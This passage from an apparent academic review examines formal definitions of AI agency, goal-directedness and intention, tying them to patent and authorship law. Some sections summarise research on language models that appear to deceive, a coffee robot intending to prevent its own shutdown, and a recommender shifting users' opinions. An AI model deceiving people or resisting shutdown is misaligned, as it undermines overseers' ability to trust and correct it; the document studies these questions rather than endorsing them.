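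Kim and colleagues would first ask whether inventions made without human input deserve patents at all, given that patents raise prices. If AI makes inventing very cheap, people may need less incentive to invent. Beach dismissed the worry that machines would flood the patent system, partly because a person must still apply for each patent. But one person with a fast enough system could file thousands of applications.

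## Agency as behaviour best predicted by a goal

Justice Beach asked who sets an AI system's goal, which presupposes that it has one. One way to check is to assume that the system has a particular goal, predict what it will do, and see how often the prediction is correct. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating machines this way in 1971, and AI researchers have since tried to quantify his idea.

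### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways a player might predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the player would use the laws of nature to trace the machine's electrical state forward, which Dennett called a "pointless and herculean labor". From the design stance, the player would read the program and follow its instructions, assuming nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, the player would assume the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and work out the best move. Dennett thought the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict any other way.

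Dennett called anything that people can predict in this way an intentional system. Calling a computer an intentional system does not imply that it really has beliefs and desires. Dennett thought doubts on this point were misplaced, because the player will make the same predictions whether they call these things beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". His definition requires only a pattern in the behaviour, not the separate mental act required by the AZT judges' account of conception.

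One objection is that this makes agency depend on how clever the observer is. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, without treating anyone as having beliefs. He argues that they would still miss something objective, because some patterns in human behaviour are visible only from the intentional stance. If a bridge closes, for example, the Martians would need a separate physical explanation for each commuter's detour, whereas "they are going home" explains them all.

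*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay for alignment researchers, concludes that people should ask how much sense it makes to treat future AI systems as agents, rather than argue about whether they will "be agents". That requires a measure, and the existence of a goal-based description isn't enough, because McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system has at least one description in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. Such a description can even specify exactly what a system does if the system is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same circumstances, like the clockwork mouse that always turns left.

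So a definition has to specify what makes a goal-based description good. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs would, and whether the system then acts as well as those beliefs allow. The other definitions here use only behaviour, and they differ in what the goal-based prediction must outperform.

### Agents and devices

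*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tests a goal-based explanation of behaviour against a mechanical one. It describes a device by a rule that directly specifies how the device responds to its inputs, and an agent by a goal from which an observer can work out the agent's actions.

Three of Dennett's examples show how a goal-based description might compare with a mechanical one. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". The part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that proposes moves only reacts to the board and does not search ahead, but "it wants to win" is still a far shorter description than the mechanical one, which would be an enormous list of numbers.

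To turn this into a calculation, Orseau and colleagues begin by giving "agent" and "device" equal chances. They list many possible devices, work out how probable each one makes the observed actions, and take a weighted average. They do the same for agents with many possible goals, allowing for some mistakes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

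P(agent) = agent average ÷ (agent average + device average)

If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, and the observed behaviour has an average probability of 1 in 1,000 for agents and 1 in 9,000 for devices, the probability that an agent produced it is 90%.

An experiment tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and the contents of the next cell. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually took the shortest way there. I have converted the results to odds.

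| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | Agent | More than 100 trillion to 1 |
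| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is strong evidence of a goal because the balloon was hard to reach, and something without a goal would probably not have reached it. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains everything the triangle did on the wall-following path, so we don't need to say that it wants to avoid walls.

Other results depend on the researchers' choices. The triangle that switched balloons looks like an agent only if the list includes agents that change their minds. Without them, the device explanation predicts its path much better. Neither kind of explanation predicted the random path well, but the method has no third option, so it classified the path as a device's.

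The result also depends on the choice of weights. In the most general version of the theory, Orseau and colleagues consider every possible device program and give shorter ones more weight. One of those programs could contain a planner that finds the best way to reach a goal, so the length of the planner's code limits how far the agent explanation can outscore the device explanation. They could instead penalize devices for slow computation. Agents' planning would then go unpenalized and everything might look like an agent, so the researchers suggest a handicap for agents to compensate. They call the resulting probability subjective and say it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

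### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its behaviour better than a random guess does.

A goal doesn't predict much by itself unless the system is perfect. A mouse that wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell will sometimes go the wrong way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore construct a whole family of policies for each utility function, with one policy for each average utility that a system could achieve. (If several policies tie, the family includes them all.)

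Of all the policies that achieve a given average, they choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, because it assumes nothing beyond how successful the system is. For a choice between options with probabilities p, entropy is the sum of −p ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the choice is certain and ln 2, or about 0.69, for a fair coin.

Suppose a mouse finds the cheese 90% of the time, and the cheese is equally often on the left and the right. The maximum entropy policy with this success rate finds it 90% of the time on each side. A mouse that always succeeded on the left and succeeded 80% of the time on the right would have the same overall success rate, but wanting cheese would not explain its bias toward the left.

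For a single decision, these policies choose each action with probability proportional to e^(β × the action's expected utility), where β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0, the system acts at random. As β increases from 0, it chooses better actions more often, and when β is negative, it chooses worse actions more often.

The score uses whichever β predicts the system best:

score = average of [ln(probability that the policy gave to the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of available actions)]

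The second term is how well a uniform guess would do. When the system makes several decisions, the score adds them up.

For the mouse, let finding the cheese be worth +1 and missing it −1. A policy from the family then goes toward the cheese with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β). If the real mouse does so 90% of the time, the best fit is β = ln 3, or about 1.1, which makes the predicted probability 90% as well. The score is

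0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

This is ln 2 minus the entropy of a 90/10 choice, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Other values of β give lower scores. A policy that assigns the mouse a 99% chance of success scores 0.22, because each failure lowers its score sharply, and one that assigns 70% scores 0.25.

The score measures evidence. For example, if the mouse goes toward the cheese on nine of ten turns, that exact record is about 40 times as probable under the 90% policy as under coin-tossing.

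| Mouse | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes toward it 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| Goes toward it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Turns at random | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 |
| Goes away from it 90% of the time | 0.37 |

The clockwork mouse finds the cheese half the time, so no policy in the family predicts its turns better than chance, and it scores 0. The mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as the one that seeks it, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases, but they leave it out for simplicity.

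Researchers often don't know which goal to test. They might suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. The score is then the highest that any utility function in a chosen set achieves. If the set contains every function of whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three need testing: wanting it, wanting to avoid it and not caring. For larger sets, a neural network can represent the utility function, and a program adjusts the network to improve the predictions. The program may not find the best function, so its result is only a lower bound on the score.

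MacDermott and colleagues proved several properties of the measure:

- **Rescaling makes no difference.** Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because halving β cancels it out. In an older method that fixes β, doubling the value of cheese would make the same mouse look more goal-directed.
- **The score has limits.** The minimum is 0, which a random policy gets. The maximum is the sum of ln(number of options) over all the decisions, and a system reaches it if its policy is the only best one or the only worst one. Longer tasks have higher maximums because they give more opportunities to observe the goal, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.
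- **A system scores 0 for anything it can't affect.** A mouse can't be goal-directed toward the weather.
- **Means can look like ends.** If a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier one. A mouse that wants to eat cheese will seem at least as interested in being next to the cheese. Researchers therefore don't have to wait for a distant outcome to find evidence of a goal, but they may not be able to tell from behaviour which outcome the system ultimately wants.

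They tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent walks from one top corner to the other while wind sometimes blows it toward a cliff. A perfect policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square. Its score fell to 18.9 when they widened the goal to four squares, because more policies would have done well and success was weaker evidence of trying. Searching for an unknown utility function still gave a score of about 35, because the policy consistently headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained that better. With a single goal square, the search found 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true function, which illustrates that the search gives only a lower bound.

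In another test, a policy that acted randomly about one time in ten scored only 2.4 for the true reward. The score probably dropped so steeply because maximum entropy policies make mistakes less often when they lose more reward, whereas these random steps were just as likely beside the cliff as anywhere else. A competent system can therefore get a low score if it makes errors to which the model assigns low probability.

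The choice of what to measure is a bigger problem. The clockwork mouse scores 0 for cheese but the full 0.69 for turning left. Any deterministic policy scores the maximum for a goal defined over its own actions, so measuring whether a language model is goal-directed toward the text it writes would be uninformative. Researchers can also miss a goal by leaving out the relevant variable. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score is a lack of evidence for a goal, not proof that there isn't one.

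The measure also can't distinguish planning from a well-placed reflex. A mechanical mouse with a sensor that turns it toward the smell of cheese would score 0.69, the same as a live mouse that never makes a mistake. Orseau and colleagues' method would at least compare the reflex with the goal as explanations of the behaviour, and would probably put this mouse near the thermostat. The two mice might behave differently in unfamiliar surroundings, but the score covers only the circumstances in which they were observed. Causal definitions of agency deal with this by considering what a system would do if its environment changed.

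### Willingness and capability in language models

A low score can also mean that the system is trying hard and isn't very good. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (full-ability result − random result)

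Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm tall on average, a model's abilities should allow 17 cm, and it builds one of 16.5 cm. The model has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain over random choices, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

The hard part is finding out what the model could do. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into smaller ones and tested the model on those separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading was off by around 10%. The researchers first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. To get the full-ability result, they then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always picked the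 two blocks it believed were tallest.

In a second task, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In another version, the model had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would interrupt it. The last version combined everything, so the model had to measure, plan and build.

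The experiments, run in March and April 2025, tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each setup. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got a reading of 11.32 cm for one of them, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took none and built a worse tower than it could have.

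Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o show why it is useful to distinguish ability from use. They built towers to order almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, with some exceptions, in a similar order for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

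Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

Everitt and colleagues emphasized that most models were not fully goal-directed. *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that the test was already mostly saturated. Both descriptions are fair, but the best models of early 2025 had almost no room to improve on this test, so it can't show whether today's much stronger models are more goal-directed.

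It is also unclear whether unwillingness caused the missing few percent. A model might measure and build well but fail to see how to combine the two, which would be a lack of planning ability. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, though on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the shortfall either, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time. Developers may also have trained the models to be brief. A model that stops measuring to save time may be pursuing a different goal very effectively, and the test covers only the goal in the prompt.

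A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), compares a language model's moves in a grid world with the best possible ones and examines its internal representations. The model coped with changes that did not make the grid harder, and with having to reach one goal to get to another. But things that looked like goals influenced it even when they were irrelevant to the task. Like Everitt and colleagues, the researchers warn that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than of goal-directedness.

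*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias and variance. On a multiple-choice test, a model that always picks the same wrong answer has a bias, while one that picks a different answer each time has variance. Bias is what one would expect from a system consistently pursuing the wrong goal, whereas variance looks more like an industrial accident. In an artificial test environment, variance made up a growing share of the error as models got larger. If that holds for real systems, a larger model's remaining failures could be harder to predict from any single goal, even if it fails less often.

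*Utility Engineering* (2025) found more order in models' preferences. The researchers asked language models to choose between outcomes, fitted utility functions to the answers, and concluded that the models had coherent values. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model could prefer outcomes consistently and still behave erratically on long tasks.

### What courts infer from conduct

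Courts also rely on conduct, as they did with Burroughs Wellcome's draft application, but they use it to establish what someone produced and whether it came from them. They don't normally ask which goal best explains the behaviour. Whether the company's employees were trying to cure AIDS, earn a bonus or beat a rival, the draft was equally good evidence that they had conceived the use of AZT. A researcher measuring goal-directedness would want to know which goal they had, because each predicts different behaviour if, say, the bonus disappeared or the rival gave up.

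Showing a goal can also take more evidence than showing conception. One complete, dated description can be enough to show conception. It takes many turns toward the cheese to show a goal, because a single turn is at most twice as probable for a mouse that wants cheese as for one that is equally likely to turn either way.

Patent law also doesn't require inventors to do their best. A chemist who finds a new drug with little effort is its inventor, even if she could have found a better one by working harder. An AI system that did the same would score low on Everitt and colleagues' measure. A system that used all its abilities and found nothing would score 1, but there would be no invention for a court to rule on.

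## Agency and intention as causal structure

A mechanical mouse with a cheese sensor and a live mouse that never makes a mistake behave alike as long as nothing changes. They would behave differently if the floor were covered in ice that usually made a mouse slide the opposite way from where it steps. After a few failures, the live mouse would learn to step away from the cheese, while the mechanical one would keep stepping toward the smell and usually sliding away from it.

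*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper contrasts a company that sets a price with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If customers became more sensitive to price and the company knew, it would probably change its price. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, so it is not an agent, even though it blocks the pipe perfectly. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices could mistake such accidents for agency, because it covers only what a system actually does.

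### Finding agents by experiment

In Kenton and colleagues' own example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left, and the mouse has to move without seeing it. One time in four, the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. If it steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it steps left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times in four, the two figures swap and stepping left is better. They also swap if the cheese is usually on the left. If both things change at once, stepping right is best again.

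The causal model has three ordinary variables: which way the mouse steps, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a mechanism variable, which is the rule that governs it. Here the rules are the mouse's policy, the chance of slipping, and the chance that the cheese is on each side. Carrying the mouse once to the right-hand square changes an ordinary variable and gives the mouse no opportunity to adapt. Permanently icing the floor changes the rule for slipping, and the mouse can learn about that change over many attempts.

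An experimenter can look for agents in four steps:

1. Change one rule at a time, hold the others fixed, and record which rules respond.
2. When a policy responds, cut off the effects of the system's actions and try again. If the policy was adapting for the sake of those effects, it will stop responding.
3. Restore those effects, and cut off the later effects of whatever the experimenter changed. If the policy still responds, the system cares about that variable for its own sake. If not, the variable was only a means.
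4. Label the variable that adapts a decision and the variable that matters for its own sake a utility. Decisions and utilities linked in this way belong to the same agent.

A thermostat, for example, switches a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Suppose an electrician then rewires the heater so that it cools the room. Kenton and colleagues describe this rewiring, and the other rows in the table follow from their algorithm.

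| What changes | Finished thermostat | Thermostat and its designers, who know of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "On" now cools the room | Still switches on when the room is cold | They redesign it to switch on when the room is hot |
| "On" now cools, but the switch is disconnected | Same rule | No reason to redesign it |
| "On" now cools, but nobody minds the temperature | Same rule | No reason to redesign it |
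| "On" still heats, but people now want the room cold | Same rule | They redesign it to stay off |

The finished thermostat never changes its rule, so it isn't an agent, but the thermostat and its designers together are. Their rule depends on the wiring only when the switch works and somebody cares about the temperature, so the wiring matters as a means to the goal of a comfortable room.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the algorithm identifies the right decisions and goals under two sets of assumptions. The proof assumes that agents always choose the best available policy and never switch between equally good ones without a reason. It also assumes that the experimenter can set every rule freely and that the system can learn how the rules were set. Real systems often adapt slowly or badly, so an experimenter could easily fail to recognize one as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues, who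 proposed the maximum entropy measure, also object that the definition doesn't specify what counts as a mechanism variable, so the same causal model can give different answers.

### Why the designers may be part of the agent

Many AI systems are like the thermostat. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Once training ends, its policy is usually fixed, and only retraining would adapt it to a changed world. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces. They consider this an insight because simple agents "often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them".

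The drawback is that almost any manufactured object passes the test if its makers are counted as part of the system. For example, people would have designed the corkscrew differently if all bottles had screw tops. To find out whether a machine is itself an agent, one has to leave its makers out and see if it still adapts.

Including the training process can matter for safety, however. A system that recommends videos might push people toward extreme opinions because their clicks then become easier to predict. Other researchers had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a user model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. In a standard causal diagram, such a system seemed to have no incentive to change anyone's mind. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build the user model from records of how people responded. If people's opinions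 shifted differently after watching a video, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then adapt to its own influence on people, which the original diagram did not show.

Language models are harder to classify because their internal settings are normally fixed after training, yet they can respond to new information in a prompt.

### Intending an outcome

An agent can cause many things it doesn't intend. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) started from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they wouldn't have acted without being able to affect it. This fails when a person has two sufficient reasons to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill two people, and either death alone would make it worth the risk of jail. He would still plant it if it could kill only one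 of them, whichever one that was, so he seems to intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would leave him no reason to plant the bomb if they were going to happen anyway. That set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a definition of intention for AI systems. Under that definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

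In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payout at 100 and the effort of starting the fire at −10, and doesn't care about the car.

| Situation | Value of starting the fire | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 90 | 0 |
| Bob gets the payout whatever he does | 90 | 100 |
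| Alice's car is destroyed whatever he does | 90 | 0 |

If the payout were guaranteed whether or not he started the fire, he would have no reason to start it, so he intended to get the payout. He would still have a reason if the car's destruction were guaranteed instead, so destroying the car was a side effect, although he foresaw it.

The formal version is set in a causal influence model, which is a causal model with the agent's decisions and utilities marked. It compares the agent's actual policy with an alternative that the agent could have followed:

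average utility of the actual policy ≤ average utility of the alternative, with the outcomes in Y fixed as the actual policy would have made them

If this holds and no smaller set would do, the agent intended the outcomes in Y. Requiring the smallest set excludes side effects. For example, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Y contains all three. It doesn't contain the charity's newsletter, which she also starts to receive, because removing the newsletter doesn't change the comparison.

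The definition also fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where this is necessary. Suppose a recommendation system's goal is to keep its user watching, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The system intends the user to watch when its choice of video makes the difference, but not when the user would have "watched" anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can give the opposite result, because it requires the intended outcome to be the best one the agent considers possible, and the best outcome might be a sleeping user. Ward and colleagues proved that, under their definition, an agent intends only outcomes that its decisions actually cause in its own view of the world.

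An agent also intends the means to its goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and operate the espresso machine, because it would skip either step if it were already done. If someone might switch the robot off before it finished, it would also intend to prevent that. Alignment researchers particularly worry about this kind of intention because almost any goal could lead to it.

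Whether a person intends an outcome can depend on how finely the causal model divides events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a person who diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it from killing five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the person intends only the collision. If it treats them as a single event, the person intends the death.

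Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also make praise depend on intention, so a person deserves none for a good outcome they did not intend. Patent law is less strict, since it also protects accidental discoveries.

### Tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

An experimenter cannot directly observe an AI system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues added a behavioural version of the definition. In this version, the experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system's policy changes. They proved that both versions give the same answer if the system chooses the best policy in every altered environment and changes policy only when it gains by doing so.

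Ward and colleagues first applied this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, which practically guaranteed that it would get the coin, it still ran to the end of the level. They concluded that this agent had not intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so they concluded that it had intended to get the coin.

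A full test would have to check every combination of outcomes, which is infeasible. The first result shows only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running to the end.

With GPT-4, Ward and colleagues guaranteed outcomes by adding information to the conversation.

| GPT-4's situation | What they changed | How GPT-4 responded | Did it intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is already on its way | It recommended aspirin instead of telling the user to call for help | Yes, it intended the user to get help |
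| It has to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | It stopped hinting | Yes |
| It has to make the user say "banana" | The user says "apple" | It went on hinting at a yellow fruit | No, it did not intend "apple" |
| The user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | It moved on to "banana" | Yes, it intended "monkey" as a means |
| A user wants a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | The user already knows how to make C-4 | It refused to translate | Apparently, it intended to teach the user to make C-4 |

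These are individual demonstrations and don't give success rates, and the last one exposes a weakness. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations for that result. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the new sentence named the explosive, in which case it hadn't intended to teach anyone to make the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome.

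Changing the prompt has a more general problem, because the definition requires a change of policy and a fixed policy can produce different replies to different prompts. A printed phrase book, for example, has different answers for different questions but doesn't adapt to anything. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the idea of a policy applies to language models, and they counted any reply with a different meaning as a change. They defend this by arguing that GPT-4 adapts fairly robustly across many tasks, from programming to translation.

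They also cite a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents in detail. If an agent is told of each local change to its environment and always responds with a nearly optimal policy, its responses determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its goal. If its responses are optimal, the model is exact. For instance, a mouse that changes direction exactly when slipping becomes more likely than not must in some sense have registered how the ice affects its chance of eating. The theorem makes it more reasonable to talk about an AI system's beliefs, but only if the system adapts that well.

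### When a changed answer is evidence

Work since 2024 has mostly been about this condition. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that language models may adapt for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt. He is more willing to call a system an agent if it adapts robustly across many environments to achieve coherent goals. Agency is one of his conditions for personhood, and he found the evidence on whether current systems meet those conditions "surprisingly inconclusive".

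Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes how apparent intention can arise by chance. Suppose a program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to say it did. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, which looks like deceit. Shkolnikov suggests comparing denials of real trades with confessions to imaginary ones. Denying a real trade protects the profits, while a false confession gains nothing, so a model that lies for advantage should favour the denial. An unreliable model might do either.

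This is close to Ward and colleagues' test, because both depend on what the action would achieve. In experiments on two families of language models, Shkolnikov found behaviour that looked deceptive without the mechanism that was supposed to be behind it. But in some cases, what the recipient knew affected whether the model preferred to deceive.

By that standard, the "deceptive intention score" in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) is weak evidence of intention. The researchers gave language models puzzles about whether one person could contact another through a chain of links, and calculated the score from the pattern of errors. Most models had nonzero scores, with GPT-4.1 leaning toward concealment and o4-mini toward fabrication. The errors were therefore systematic, but systematic errors don't require intention, as a clock that always runs five minutes fast shows. To show intention in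 Ward and colleagues' sense, the researchers would have to guarantee the outcome the errors were supposed to achieve and check whether the errors stopped.

Others have applied the test to designers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) credits the test to Ward and colleagues, calls it "behavioral rather than mentalistic", and treats an outcome as intentional if the reason for an algorithm's structure is to cause that outcome. As with the redesigned thermostat, this places much of the purpose in the people who made the system. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, cites a well-known textbook that describes the attempt to find a formal definition of intention as "the road to hell", and reports that there is still no agreed one.

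### Intending to write a joint work

In discussing the rule that co-authors must intend to merge their contributions, the D.C. Circuit remarked that machines do not intend anything. Researchers could check that claim experimentally using Ward and colleagues' test.

A lyricist can either fit her words to a composer's tune or write a free-standing poem. A finished song is worth 10 to her, but the effort of fitting the words reduces that to 7. The composer can't use the poem, so it is worth nothing to her, and she fits the words. If the composer promised to turn whatever she wrote into a song, the poem would be worth 10 and she would write that instead. She therefore intends to merge her words with the music.

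A second lyricist gets a fee worth 10 for words that fit the tune and doesn't care whether anybody uses them. Promising her that the poem will become a song gives her no reason to write it, since she would lose the fee. For her, the merger is a side effect. (If she got paid only when the song came out, the merger would be a means to the fee, and she would intend it.)

A court might well find that the second lyricist also had the required intention, since she knew her words were for a song. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent, where the person wants the outcome. Indirect intent extends to the almost certain side effects of what the person wants. For example, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. If indirect intent is enough for a joint work, the test is too strict.

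Now suppose a novelist and an AI system write alternate chapters of a book. The system looks up details in her chapters and picks up her unfinished plot lines. Each lookup uses part of a limited budget that it could otherwise spend on improving its own chapters. This cost is important, because a system that can check for free has no reason to stop. An experimenter could then rerun the system with different information:

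- **An editor will make any chapter fit the novelist's.** A system that was checking in order to merge the chapters should stop and spend its budget elsewhere.
- **The chapters will appear as unrelated stories.** It should stop in this case as well, because checking can no longer produce a single novel.
- **An editor will correct the spelling.** It should carry on checking, because this has nothing to do with merging.

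If the system made the same checks every time, the merger would probably be a side effect of a habit, such as continuing any text in a consistent way. If it changed its behaviour only in the first two cases, across many stories and wordings, that would be good evidence of an intention to merge. The variety is necessary because, as the C-4 example showed, a single sentence can change a model's behaviour for unrelated reasons. Examining the probabilities the model gave to checking and not checking would also help, since one randomly selected action may not be the more probable one.

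Asking the system afterwards whether it meant to write a joint novel would be much less useful. As Shkolnikov points out, the question changes the state from which a language model answers, so the answer doesn't show that the intention existed earlier. But if someone had saved the model and the conversation, the experimenter could rerun the original moment of writing under different conditions, which no court can do with a human co-author.

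The novelist's instructions may have given the system its goal. Shkolnikov argues that assigning an objective to a character in a prompt does not by itself make it the model's own. That matters for whether the system came up with the goal independently, but a human who joins a project at a novelist's request can still intend to write a joint book. Ward and colleagues also counted "banana" as intended, even though they had told GPT-4 to elicit it.

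When a human and a robot share exactly the same utility, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The researchers recognise this as a mistake and hope to correct it. For now, if the novelist and the AI system both wanted only the best possible joint novel, the algorithm could not identify them as two agents.

### What judges may mean by intending

A judge could accept all of these results and still deny that the system intended anything. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), courts in common-law countries such as Britain and the United States have often left "intent" undefined, trusting jurors to share an everyday understanding of it. The paper uses Duff's three-part account, in which the person wants an outcome, believes that an action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.

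The experiments with the novel bear most directly on the third part, because they show whether the system's action depends on what it would achieve. They support the other two parts only indirectly. The paper suggests that a reward might count as something like a desire, but finds belief more doubtful in "model-free" systems, which learn which actions lead to reward without modeling their surroundings. Such a system may repeat an action that worked in training without representing why it worked.

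Richens and Everitt's theorem is a partial answer, because a system that adapts well enough to every relevant change must contain the information that a belief would provide. As with having a mind, much depends on whether intending requires consciousness. This kind of adaptation may be enough if consciousness isn't required. Otherwise, the experiments measured the wrong thing, and even better adaptation would not be enough. The D.C. Circuit may have meant the stricter view, since it mentioned machines' lack of minds in the same sentence.

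Whichever view is right, the novelist could be the book's only legal author under the human authorship requirement, even if an AI co-writer fully intended to write it with her.

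## Whether agency can be measured independently of the observer

To test whether the novelist's AI co-writer intended to merge the chapters, someone first had to choose its lookups as the behaviour to watch and the merger as the goal to test. All the formal definitions need choices like these. If different choices give different answers, and nothing about the system makes one of them correct, then nobody can say whether the system is an agent without also saying which choices they made.

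### Four choices

Abel and colleagues argue that this is true of every measurement of agency. They take their four conditions for agency largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and others, and argue that an observer must make a commitment before checking each one. They call these four commitments a reference frame.

The first commitment is the choice of the system's boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, the boundary of a program that learns with a neural network could include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Some properties of the agent, including which policy is best for it, can change with the boundary.

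The second is how to tell what causes the system's actions. A wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. A causal model can express this difference, but somebody has to choose its variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method for finding agents depends on that choice.

The third is what counts as a real goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule these out, an observer needs another principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that predict behaviour well.

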